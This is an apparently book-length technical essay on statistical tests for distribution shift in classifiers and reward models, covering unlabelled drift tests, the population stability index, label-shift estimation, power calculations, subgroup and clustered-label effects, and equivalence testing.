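A bank may wait a year to learn which of its new borrowers default. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain that banks therefore compare the attributes of current customers with those of the customers used to build the model. This comparison needs no labels, so it can give an early warning that the inputs have changed, but it can't show whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

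### Why no such test can detect population C

In population C the classifier's error rate is 35% instead of 15%, but the inputs have the same distribution as in the source. Any test that uses labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases will raise an alarm on C exactly as often as on a fresh sample from the source. This is because the inputs, the model's outputs and confidence, and the outputs of any other models all depend only on the inputs, so their joint distribution is the same in both populations. If the test's false-alarm rate is 5%, its power against C is also 5%, at any sample size.

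The change is easy to detect with a few labels. If the developer knows the source error rate is 15% and raises an alarm at 13 or more errors in 50 labelled cases, the false-alarm rate is 3% and the power against C is 93%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this limit. Without further assumptions about the classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine its target accuracy if and only if they determine the target relation of label to input. The proof starts with two relations that fit everything the developer can observe but disagree at some inputs. A classifier can predict 0 wherever the first relation makes a positive label more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes one less likely. This classifier makes more errors under the first relation, and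 unlabelled data can't show which relation holds.

The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two relations. A particular classifier can have the same error rate under different relations, as the one in the running example does in the source and in population B. But the inputs are also the same in C, so the developer can't tell from them whether the new population is B or C.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limitation for prediction sets, which list several plausible labels for a case instead of one. The sets are meant to contain the true label in a stated share of the cases of every class. The paper constructs two target populations with identical inputs. In one, a certain class occurs only among inputs that the model handles well, and in the other it also occurs among inputs that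 the model handles badly. Without labels, any method has to treat the two populations alike, so it either misses too many cases in the second or returns needlessly large sets in the first. The paper's procedure therefore uses some labelled target cases. With ten classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, it needs at least 57 per class before it can set any useful limit.

Han and colleagues stress that guarantees are still possible without labels under an assumption that links the two populations, such as covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how much more common any combination of input and label can become. In the running example, if no combination becomes more than three times as common, the error rate can't exceed 45%. Population C is exactly at this limit, because cases with X = 0 and a positive label rise from 5% to 15% of the total. The bound is correct but loose, and the developer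 can't check the condition without labels.

### Comparing inputs

Tests that compare inputs still answer a useful question, and they differ in which part of the input distribution they compare.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numerical feature at a time. For every value, it computes the share of cases at or below that value in each sample, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The null hypothesis is that the feature has the same distribution in both populations. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about 0.06. In population A, where X is 1 in 90% of cases instead of 50%, the gap is 0.4, so the test would almost certainly reject. A developer who tests 50 features separately has to correct for the number of tests, for example by running each one at the 0.1% level.

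Tests of single features can't detect a change in how features combine. Suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" half the time in both the source and the target, but they are independent in the source and always equal in the target. Two of the four combinations found in the source then never occur in the target.

Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the features jointly. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, and computes

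MMD² = (average similarity within source) + (average similarity within target) − 2 × (average similarity between source and target).

If similarity is 1 for identical cases and 0 otherwise, the example gives 0.25 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25. If the distribution had not changed, the result would be zero. For continuous features, developers often use a Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity as a value that falls smoothly with distance. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are equal. To find a p-value, developers pool the samples, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a larger discrepancy than the original split.

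Another way to compare all the features is to train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases and measure its success on held-out cases. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking data, measures success by the probability that the classifier ranks a random target case above a random source case, counting ties as half. This is 0.5 if the classifier can't tell the populations apart. With the two yes-or-no features, the best classifier reaches 0.75, but a logistic regression without a product of the two features stays at 0.5. As with maximum mean discrepancy, the null hypothesis is that both populations have the same joint distribution of inputs, but the test can detect only differences that the classifier can learn.

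### Comparing outputs

A developer can apply the same tests to the model's outputs. The null hypothesis is then only that the outputs have the same distribution on both populations, so the test ignores changes in the inputs that don't affect the outputs. DataEval describes this as an advantage, because a change in lighting doesn't trigger an alarm if it leaves an image classifier's confidence unchanged.

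In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance Over Time*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) monitor the confidence of a model trained on nine of the ten handwritten digits and then shown the tenth. A model usually becomes less confident about a class it has never seen, but this isn't guaranteed. If a model trained on cats and dogs calls rabbits "dog" with its usual confidence, the distribution of confidence stays the same while accuracy falls.

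Repeated checks inflate false alarms here too, so Ackerman and colleagues use a method that recalculates its threshold over time to control the rate.

### The population stability index

Banks most often use the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst divides a feature or the model's output into B bins and compares the share of source cases in each bin, p_i, with the share of target cases, q_i:

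PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i / q_i).

The population stability index (PSI) is zero if each bin has the same share of both samples and infinite if a bin is empty in only one of them. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis. Under these cut-offs, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean that the bank has to rebuild the model.

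These cut-offs are misleading in the running example. With unlimited data, population A has a PSI of 0.88, even though rebuilding the model there would gain nothing, while population C has a PSI of zero.

The cut-offs are also the same for every sample size. Two samples from the same population rarely have exactly the same share in each bin, and every mismatch adds to the PSI. Yurdakul and Naranjo showed in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that, without a shift, the PSI is approximately (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bins and n and m are the sample sizes. With ten bins, its expected value is about 9(1/n + 1/m). The table applies this approximation to ten bins and two samples of equal size from the same population.

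| Cases in each sample | Expected PSI | Chance of exceeding 0.1 | Chance of exceeding 0.25 | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 19% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | Almost 0 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.0034 |

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model Monitoring*, checked the approximation with 10,000 simulations and found an average PSI of 0.0183, close to the theoretical 0.0180. These figures fit samples of 1,000 cases, not the 500 stated in the paper, for which the formula gives 0.036. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each sample when using these critical values.

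In small samples, the fixed cut-offs raise many false alarms. Potgieter and colleagues treat the source shares as known exactly and find that, with 50 cases in ten bins, the PSI reaches 0.25 in 24% of simulations without any shift. Some banks do have portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers. They also criticise the cut-off for missing shifts in large samples, because a shift with a true PSI of 0.1 reaches 0.25 in 55% of simulations with 50 cases but only 0.03% with 500. This criticism is weaker, because a precise estimate of 0.1 should fall below 0.25, and the larger sample gives that correct result far more often. The choice of 0.25 is still arbitrary, since it has no fixed connection to the model's losses.

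Replacing the cut-offs with critical values causes the opposite problem in large samples, where a test can detect trivial differences. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%. This treats the original 50% as exact; if it also came from a sample of 100,000, the p-value would be about 2.5%. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose a test whose null hypothesis allows for a tolerable change, such as a shift of up to five percentage points in each bin's share. An alarm is then evidence that the inputs have shifted by more than a stated amount, but population C still passes.

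### If only the label frequencies have changed

Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so the classifier's rates of correct and mistaken predictions for each class also stay the same. These rates make up the confusion matrix, which the developer can estimate from labelled source cases. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses this matrix to recover the new label frequencies.

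With two classes, let t be the share of positive cases that the classifier labels positive, f the share of negative cases that it labels positive, and π the unknown share of positive cases in the target population. The share of cases that the classifier labels positive there is tπ + f(1 − π). If the developer observes that this share is s, then

π = (s − f) / (t − f).

In the running example, t is 0.889 and f is 0.182. If the classifier labels 64% of new cases positive, π is 0.648. The error rate is then 0.648 × 0.111 + 0.352 × 0.182 = 13.6%, slightly lower than in the source.

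The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as its confusion matrix is invertible, which with two classes means that t and f differ. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) adds the condition that every class in the target population also occurs in the source. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that inverting the matrix of a weak classifier magnifies small errors. If t is 0.55 and f is 0.45, an error of one percentage point in s becomes an error of ten points in π.

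The method can use the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its predicted labels. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes this version and an alternative that estimates the label frequencies by maximum likelihood. The alternative treats the predicted probabilities as correct and can do worse than the confusion-matrix method when applied naively.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) points out that under label shift, where the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, any change in the overall input distribution must come from the label frequencies. A two-sample test on predicted labels is then a test of equal label frequencies.

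Under concept shift, the method gives wrong estimates with no sign of error. The classifier labels half the cases positive in both B and C, so the method returns the source values of 45% positive labels and a 15% error rate. The true share of positive labels in B is 55%, though the estimated error rate is correct. In C, the estimated share is correct, but the true error rate is 35%.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. In population A, the classifier predicts positive for 90% of cases, which under label shift would require 102% of the true labels to be positive. But unlabelled data can never confirm label shift, because population C passes every such check even though it did not undergo label shift.

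### If only the inputs have changed

Under covariate shift, the error rate at each input stays the same, so the developer can reweight the source errors to match the new mix of inputs. With the weights of 1.8 and 0.2 from the earlier section, the estimate for population A is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%, which is correct. This works only if the new inputs lie within the source range.

A classifier's average confidence is a simpler estimate of its accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if its predictions are correct as often as its confidence implies, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. In the running example, confidence is 90% at X = 0 and 80% at X = 1. The average over population A is 81%, which matches the classifier's accuracy there.

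Average confidence is a reliable estimate of accuracy under any covariate shift only if confidence equals the true probability of a correct prediction at every input. Calibration on the source as a whole isn't enough. A model that predicted the same labels but gave every case 85% confidence would also be calibrated on the source, where 85% of its predictions are correct. Its average confidence in population A would still be 85%, although its accuracy there is 81%.

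Garg and colleagues propose a method that depends less on calibration. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error rate. The share of target cases below the same threshold is the estimated target error rate. If 15% of source cases and 22% of target cases fall below it, the estimate is 22%. This works if the target population, like the source, has as many correct predictions below the threshold as errors above it. On newly collected ImageNet photographs, one version of the method was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. When the new photographs showed kinds of object missing from training, the same version was off by 18 points on the hardest dataset, compared with 30 for average confidence.

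A developer who doesn't know which type of shift has occurred can't choose between these estimates. If X is 1 in 64% of new cases, the same unlabelled data give an estimated error rate that rises to 16.4% under covariate shift but falls to 13.6% under label shift. Garg and colleagues prove that this conflict arises generally for a pair of overlapping Gaussian classes. The table gives the estimates for unlimited data. Average confidence gives the same values as the covariate-shift estimate.

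| Target population | True error rate | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate assuming covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | None (would need 102% positive labels) | 19% |
| B | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| C | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Label shift to 65% positive labels | 13.6% | 13.6% | 16.4% |

Unlabelled data within the source range can rule out label shift but not covariate shift, because any mix of inputs is compatible with an unchanged relation between inputs and labels.

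Developers can also fit broader models in which inputs and label frequencies change together, but these models may have several solutions. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) shows that different joint shifts can produce exactly the same input distribution. A penalty that favours small shifts will select one of them, but this is not evidence that the selected shift is the real one.

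### What this means for reward models

A developer can run a reward model on new prompts and responses and compare its rewards with those on the source data. But the developer can't compute how often the model's rankings agree with people's without collecting new human judgements.

Preference pairs don't determine a reward model's offset for each prompt, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on raw rewards can reject just because the new prompts have different offsets. Comparing the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt avoids this problem.

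Even then, an alarm is hard to interpret if the responses come from a language model that developers are training to increase its reward, because the rewards are supposed to change. Higher rewards may mean that the responses have improved, or that they contain more of the features that the reward model scores too highly.

Label-shift estimation doesn't help with preference pairs. If the developer randomises which response comes first, judges prefer the first response in half the pairs in every population, so there is no change in label frequencies to estimate.

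A reward model's confidence can be used to estimate how often judges will agree with it if the prompts and responses have changed but the judges' preferences have not. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a judge will agree with the model's ranking, and the average over all pairs is the expected agreement. This estimate fails when the judges change. In the earlier example with source weights of 2 and 1, the true error rate rises to 32% when the judges become twice as noisy, but the estimated rate stays at 19%.

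A change in judges' priorities can do more damage. If one response is a unit better on the first of the two features and the other is a unit better on the second, the source model predicts that 73% of judges will prefer the first response. If the judges' weights on the two features swap, only 27% will prefer it, but all the model's rewards and confidence estimates will stay the same.

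## How large a change a test can detect

No number of unlabelled cases can reveal the change in population C. With labels, a test can detect any change that affects the quantity it measures, but detecting a small change requires many cases. A developer can use the excess loss that the change causes, the number of parameters and the desired power to estimate how many cases a parameter test will need.

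### From excess loss to power

If the k parameters are equal in both populations, the Wald statistic W follows a chi-squared distribution with an average of k. If they differ by Δ, W approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, whose average is k + λ. The noncentrality λ measures how far the change pushes the statistic upwards. As Zimmer, Draxler and Debelak (2022), in *Power Analysis for the Wald, LR, Score, and Gradient Tests*, explain, the analyst finds it by computing the statistic at the true parameters instead of the estimates. For the Wald test,

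λ = Δᵀ (V_S + V_T)⁻¹ Δ.

Suppose each sample has n cases and I is the information matrix of a single case. Each covariance matrix is then about I⁻¹/n, so λ is about (n/2) ΔᵀIΔ. The excess log loss is about ½ ΔᵀIΔ, because the expected loss is flat at the target's best-fitting parameters and I measures how steeply it curves upwards around them. Therefore

λ ≈ n × excess loss.

With two parameters and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test needs a noncentrality of 9.63 to reach 80% power. The source model's excess loss in population B is 0.0405 nats per case (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural), so the formula gives 238 cases from each population. The Wald test's noncentrality is slightly lower, at 0.0379 per case, so it needs 254 cases from each population. Its power is about 22% with 50 cases in each sample, 40% with 100 and 98% with 500.

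The likelihood-ratio test needs 242 cases and the score test 246. These differences are small, as expected from *The local power of the gradient test* (2010), which shows that the tests' power against small changes differs only by minor terms. The formula is less accurate for large changes. In population C, where the excess loss is 0.129 nats, it gives 75 cases, but the likelihood-ratio test needs about 85 and the Wald test about 93.

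If the samples differ in size, n becomes their harmonic mean, 2n_S n_T/(n_S + n_T). This can't exceed twice the size of the smaller sample, so a huge source sample only partly makes up for a small target sample. For population B, the number of target cases needed falls to about 140 with 1,000 source cases and to about 120 with unlimited source cases. In that limit, each target case adds twice the excess loss to λ. *Bahadur efficiency of EDF based normality tests when parameters are estimated* (2021) cites a matching result for likelihood-ratio tests, in which each case adds evidence equal to twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The excess log loss equals that divergence when the model's form is right.

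The excess loss grows with the square of the change, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many cases. In the running example, a rise of 0.1 in the log-odds at both inputs takes 15,400 cases from each population. A rise of 0.1 in the slope alone takes 24,000, because the slope affects only the cases with X = 1. A simulation in *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* shows a similar contrast in questionnaire data. Changing only how strongly an answer depends on the measured trait had a much smaller effect than changing the thresholds between answers, so it was harder to detect.

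For a complicated model, the noncentrality may have no simple formula. *Statistical power of likelihood ratio and Wald tests in latent class models* estimates it by simulating one very large data set that contains the change. Dividing the test statistic by the number of simulated cases gives the noncentrality per case, which the analyst can multiply by any planned sample size.

Developers can also increase power by choosing which cases to label. *Designing to detect heteroscedasticity in a regression model* (2022) shows that, for small departures from constant variance, the inputs that maximise the noncentrality parameter also best separate the rival models in Kullback–Leibler divergence. One of its optimal designs puts half the observations at each end of the input range. In a reward model whose only feature has weight 1, a pair of responses that differ by two units carries about 2.1 times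 as much information about the weight as a pair that differ by one. Pairs with very large differences carry less, because nearly every judge makes the same choice. Choosing cases this way relies on the model having the right form, and the error rate on the selected pairs isn't the error rate in the population.

### Rejections in very large samples

By the same formula, a test with two parameters and a million cases from each population has 80% power to detect an excess loss of 0.00001 nats. In the running example, this corresponds to label probabilities of 10.1% and 80.2% instead of 10% and 80%, which would change the classifier's error rate from 15% to 14.96%.

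Joseph Berkson remarked in 1938 that a chi-square test would reject a normal curve for practically any real measurements if there were about 200,000 of them. Lindsay and Liu (2009), who quote him in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, propose describing a misfit by the sample size at which a test would detect it half the time. This measure doesn't depend on how many cases the analyst has.

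Two of their examples show that a test statistic can be misleading by itself. In a table of 25,263 cases by number of children and income, the likelihood-ratio statistic for independence is 569 on 12 degrees of freedom. In a table of 592 people by eye and hair colour, it is 146 on 9 degrees of freedom. The first table has the larger statistic but a much weaker association. Assuming independence lowers the log-likelihood by 0.011 nats per case in the first table and 0.124 in the second. To reject independence half the time, a test would need about 425 cases in the first and 32 in the second.

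A developer who reports a rejection should therefore report the excess loss too. Since W averages k + λ, a rough estimate for two samples of n cases is

excess loss ≈ (W − k) / n.

Suppose W is 20 with two parameters and a million cases in each sample. The p-value is about 0.00005, but the estimated excess loss is only 0.000018 nats, less than 0.05% of the loss in population B. A more direct way to estimate the excess loss is to compare the losses of the source model and a refitted model on target cases that neither was fitted to. This also works for losses other than log loss.

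Another remedy is to include unimportant changes in the null hypothesis. Lindsay and Liu trace this idea to Hodges and Lehmann, who in 1954 proposed a tolerance zone around the exact null hypothesis. For example, the developer could test whether the excess loss is at most 0.001 nats. With a million cases in each sample, an excess loss at that limit gives a noncentrality of about 1,000, so the test rejects only if W exceeds about 1,100, rather than 5.99. Someone still has to choose the limit, and Lindsay and Liu note that distances between distributions are hard to interpret. Excess loss is easier to interpret if the developer can relate it to a cost, such as that of mispriced loans.

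### The price of testing many parameters

Each additional parameter adds noise to W even if that parameter hasn't changed. The table gives the noncentrality needed for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the number of cases needed to detect an excess loss of 0.01 nats, about a quarter of the loss in population B.

| Parameters tested | Noncentrality needed | Cases needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
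| 1 | 7.85 | 785 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 1,620 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 4,060 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 11,700 |

For large k, the required noncentrality grows roughly with the square root of k, because the standard deviation of W under the null hypothesis is √(2k). The last row is optimistic because the chi-squared approximation is unreliable with only about 12 cases per parameter in each sample. The developer would therefore also need a better critical value, perhaps from a bootstrap.

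A developer who has some idea of what might change can test fewer directions. A direction is a combination of parameters, such as the weight on response length or a common multiplier on all the weights. With 100 parameters, a test of one direction is more likely to detect the change than the full test if that direction accounts for more than 19% of the excess loss, since 7.85 is 19% of 40.6. For a test of ten directions, those directions must together account for more than 40%. Ten directions picked at random would account for only about 10% on average, so testing fewer directions helps only if the developer has a good reason for choosing them. The developer must choose them before looking at the test data, or use separate data to choose them.

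A test of one direction can miss a change in any other. If judges start to penalise flattery but the developer tests only the weight on length, the test may flag a change no more often than it would if nothing had changed, however many pairs there are.

The developer can test all 100 parameters separately, running each test at the 0.05% level to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. If only one parameter has changed, this gives 80% power at a noncentrality of 18.7, less than half the 40.6 that the joint test needs. But if a noncentrality of 40.6 is spread evenly over all 100 parameters, the separate tests detect the change only about 20% of the time, assuming independent estimates.

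Kernel tests on the inputs also lose power as the number of features grows, even though they have no list of parameters and the error in estimating maximum mean discrepancy doesn't grow with the number of features. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) show this in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. They point out that in earlier experiments the two distributions often became more different as the number of features grew, for example because every feature was shifted, which made the tests seem better suited to high dimensions than they are. They instead keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence fixed, so that the information available to distinguish the populations stays the same.

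In one experiment, two Gaussian distributions with unit variance in every feature differ only in the mean of the first feature, by one unit. When the kernel width is set to the median distance between cases, as is usual, the squared discrepancy is about 1/(e(d + 2)) for d features. It falls from roughly 0.03 with ten features to 0.004 with 100 and 0.0004 with 1,000. The test's power fell as the number of features grew, at every kernel width tried.

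The drop in the discrepancy overstates the loss of power, because the chance variation in the statistic also shrinks, roughly as 1/√d in this example. The number of cases needed therefore grows with √d, much like the number needed for a parameter test. Setting the kernel's width to the median distance worked best for the Gaussian distributions, but much larger widths worked better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) finds that power falls much more slowly when several kernels are combined. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) proves that the kinds of difference such a test can detect depend on how fast the sample grows relative to the dimension.

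Even with a single feature, a general-purpose test can need many cases to detect a change in the shape of its distribution. Lindsay and Liu compared a normal distribution with the most similar logistic one, and a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed about 2,650 cases in each sample to detect the difference half the time.

### Sample sizes for accuracy and recall

Comparing accuracy involves only one quantity, so there is no cost of dimension. If accuracy is a_S in the source and a_T in the target, a 5% test with 80% power needs about

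n = 7.85 × [a_S(1 − a_S) + a_T(1 − a_T)] / (a_S − a_T)²

cases in each sample. The constant 7.85 is the noncentrality for one parameter. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses this kind of two-proportion calculation to plan how many test items an evaluation needs. The same formula works for recall, the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels positive, but then n counts only the positive cases.

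| Change from source to target | Needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 88% | 3,840 cases |
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 85% | 680 cases |
| Accuracy falls from 85% to 65% (population C) | 70 cases |
| Recall falls from 80% to 70% | 290 positive cases |

If 1% of cases are positive, the developer has to label about 29,000 cases from each population to find 290 positives in each. Labelling only the cases that the classifier flags would be less work, but it would leave out the positives that the classifier missed, which the developer needs to compute recall. The developer can label flagged cases at a higher rate and reweight the results, but still has to label many unflagged cases to find the missed positives.

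In population C, the parameter test needed 85 to 93 cases, and comparing accuracy takes slightly fewer. In population B, comparing accuracy can't detect the change at all. The better test depends on which change the developer needs to know about.

These figures assume that different cases come from each population. Comparing the source model with a refitted model on the same target cases needs far fewer cases, because the difficulty of individual cases largely cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons for language models. Suppose the source model is right on 88% of target cases and the refitted model on 90%. If the refitted model alone is right on 3% of cases and the source model alone on 1%, about 780 target cases are enough to detect the two-point difference. Refitting needs further labelled cases. The comparison measures excess loss, counted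 in errors, so it won't detect a fall in accuracy that refitting can't repair, as in population A.

### Changes that cancel between subgroups

An average can stay the same while performance changes in every subgroup. Suppose a population has two equally large groups and the classifier is 90% accurate on both. If accuracy falls to 85% in one and rises to 95% in the other, overall accuracy is still 90%, so a test of overall accuracy can't detect the change, however many cases it uses.

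Testing the groups separately solves the problem if the developer knows which groups to compare. Detecting a fall to 85% with one test takes about 680 cases in the affected group from each population, or 830 after correcting for two tests. With ten groups, the correction raises this to about 1,160 cases per group, or 11,600 from each population if the groups are equally large. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population would require a far larger total sample unless the developer deliberately samples from it. *evalci* offers Holm's procedure, which corrects for many comparisons and is never less powerful than dividing the false-alarm rate equally among them.

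In population B, the classifier makes more errors at X = 0 and fewer at X = 1, so the two changes cancel. Testing the error rate separately at each input requires about 280 cases from each population for an 80% chance that at least one test will reject. The joint parameter test needs a similar number, 254, because its two parameters can represent both changes.

A parameter test can also miss changes that cancel between groups if the model doesn't distinguish the groups. Suppose a reward model has one feature, and its weight is 1 for all the source judges. In the target population, the weight is 0.5 for half the judges and 1.5 for the other half. On pairs that differ by one unit, the average probability of preferring the better response falls only from 73.1% to 72.0%. Detecting this takes about 26,000 pairs from each population. If the developer records each judge's group, about 290 pairs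 in each population from the group whose weight fell are enough to detect the fall, and about 360 from the other group are enough to detect the rise. Because each group supplies half the pairs, the developer needs about 580 pairs per population in total to detect the fall, or 720 to detect the rise.

This matters because a pooled reward model then represents neither group well. Collecting more pairs from the same mixture is an inefficient way to detect the change, and it wouldn't show which group had changed.

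### Gradual drift

Gradual drift is harder to detect than a sudden change of the same total size. If the parameters move steadily by Δ over the whole series, their averages over the two halves differ by only Δ/2. A test that compares the halves then has a quarter of the noncentrality it would have if the parameters had jumped by Δ in the middle, so it needs about four times as many cases. For a steady drift from the source to population B, this means roughly 1,000 cases in each half instead of 254.

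Dropping the middle third and comparing the first third with the last reduces the factor from 4 to about 3.4. Adding a term that lets the model's parameters change linearly with time reduces it to 3. This method is the most efficient of the three if the drift is linear, but a drift that rises and then returns to its starting point may leave no linear trend.

Searching for an unknown break date with the supremum Wald test also reduces power, because its critical value is higher. With two parameters and a sudden change halfway through the series, a noncentrality of about 17 is enough for 80% power, compared with 9.63 when the date is known. In population B, this requires at most about 450 cases in each half. Changes near the end of the series are harder to detect because few cases come after them. If only the last tenth of cases come from the new population, the noncentrality is 36% of its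 value for a change in the middle.

Correcting a test for possible dependence between successive errors can make larger changes harder to detect than smaller ones. Perron and Yamamoto (2012), in *On the Usefulness or Lack Thereof of Optimality Criteria for Structural Change*, simulated regressions with 100 observations and four kinds of parameter change, from steady wandering to a single break. When the analyst knew that the errors were independent, all the tests had similar power. When the analyst had to correct for possible dependence, the power of two tests first rose with the size of the change and then fell, sometimes to zero. These were Nyblom's test, which is meant for wandering parameters, and a test by Elliott and Müller that is in theory nearly optimal for very small changes.

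Both tests estimate the noise from a model that assumes the parameters never changed. After a large change, that model's residuals stay above zero for a long stretch and below zero for another, which looks like strong dependence between errors. The correction for dependence inflates the noise estimate, which makes the change hard to detect. The supremum Wald test estimates the noise after allowing for a break, and its power didn't collapse.

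Perron and Yamamoto found the same problem in real data. The American real interest rate rose by more than seven percentage points in 1980, but Elliott and Müller's test detected no significant change in data from 1961 to 1986, even at the 10% level. The supremum Wald test did detect a change, with a statistic of 74.5 against a critical value of 8.85.

They also describe earlier work by Kim and Perron that bears on Stata's claim that supremum tests are much less powerful than average tests. Kim and Perron found the average tests inferior when the change has a fixed size. The opposite ranking comes from a theory in which the change shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Kim and Perron's result seems more relevant to a developer who mainly worries about changes large enough to do harm.

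### Labels that depend on one another

All the sample sizes so far assume independent cases, but preference pairs often come in groups labelled by the same annotator. If each annotator labels m pairs and any two results from the same annotator have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average is larger than for independent pairs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 judgements per annotator and a correlation of 0.05 between judgements by the same annotator, the required sample size grows by a factor of 3.45, so 5,000 pairs are about as informative as 1,450 independent ones. Detecting a fall in the reward model's agreement with judges from 90% to 88% would take about 13,200 pairs from each population instead of 3,840. For a parameter test, the relevant correlation is between the score vectors of an annotator's pairs, and it may differ between parameters.

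A test that ignores the dependence raises too many false alarms. In this example, a nominal 5% test of one quantity would raise a false alarm about 29% of the time. For a joint test of two parameters, the rate would be 42% if the correlation were the same for both.

Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that adds the products of deviations within each group to the usual variance. In his results for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the 9,622 questions were only as informative as roughly 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger, so the effect has to be measured in each dataset.

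Adding annotators helps much more than collecting more judgements from each one. If judgements by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05, 100 annotators can never provide the equivalent of more than 2,000 independent pairs, however many each person labels. At the same correlation, 5,000 pairs labelled by 500 annotators, ten each, are equivalent to about 3,450 independent ones.

New preference pairs also reduce variance more than repeated judgements of old ones. In an example by Miller with questions of varying difficulty, sampling a second answer to every question reduces the variance by a third, while doubling the number of independent questions halves it. The same reasoning applies to a second judgement on every preference pair.

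To test whether new prompts or responses have changed the model's performance, the developer can have the same annotators label pairs from both populations, so that their personal habits partly cancel out in the comparison. This design can't show whether a new group of annotators has different preferences.

### Showing that a change is small

When a test detects no change, it may have had too little power to detect one. With 100 labelled cases from the source and 100 from population B, the parameter test misses the change about 60% of the time. A developer who treated such a result as proof of stability would be wrong more often with less data.

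Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of 300 source cases and 90% of 300 target cases. An ordinary test finds no difference, but the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +4 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a fall in accuracy to about 86%.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test has as its null hypothesis that the two accuracies differ by at least a stated margin. The developer can claim stability only by rejecting it. In practice, the developer runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall as large as the margin and one to rule out a rise as large. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. If the true difference is at least as large as the margin, the probability of wrongly claiming stability is at most about 5%. Small samples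 make stability harder to claim because they produce wide intervals.

If true accuracy is 90% in both populations, showing with 80% power that the two accuracies differ by less than two points takes about 3,850 cases in each sample, almost the same number as detecting a fall to 88%. If only a fall matters, a single one-sided test needs about 2,780 cases in each sample to show that the fall is smaller than two points. That number rises to about 11,600 if accuracy in the new population is really 89%.

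A developer can test the parameters in the same way by setting a margin for the excess loss. With two parameters, a margin of 0.01 nats and 1,040 cases in each sample, the noncentrality at the margin is about 10.4. If the excess loss were at the margin, W would fall below 3.22 only 5% of the time, so a smaller W supports the claim that the excess loss is below 0.01 nats. If nothing has changed, W has an 80% chance of falling below 3.22. With 100 parameters, supporting the same claim takes about 4,200 cases in each sample. If the labels are correlated, the developer must first replace the covariance matrices in W with clustered ones and count effective rather than actual cases.

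The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough for the model to pass. It should reflect the largest change acceptable in use. A two-point margin may suit a spam filter but be far too wide for a rare-disease test. If that test is 99% accurate, a fall to 97% triples its error rate. Passing also supports a claim only about accuracy. With enough cases, population B would pass even though its parameters have changed, and so would the example in which one subgroup gains what another loses.

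## Experiments with reward models under known shifts

Researchers have deliberately changed the data given to reward models to measure how much the models change in response. Most measured accuracy, and some also tried to detect the change in the data from the inputs. Tests of equal parameters are hard to find among these experiments, though several produced data that would support one.

### Prompts, responses and judges

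For a preference pair with prompt x, responses a and b and label Y, the probability has three factors:

P(x, a, b, Y) = P(x) P(a, b | x) P(Y | x, a, b).

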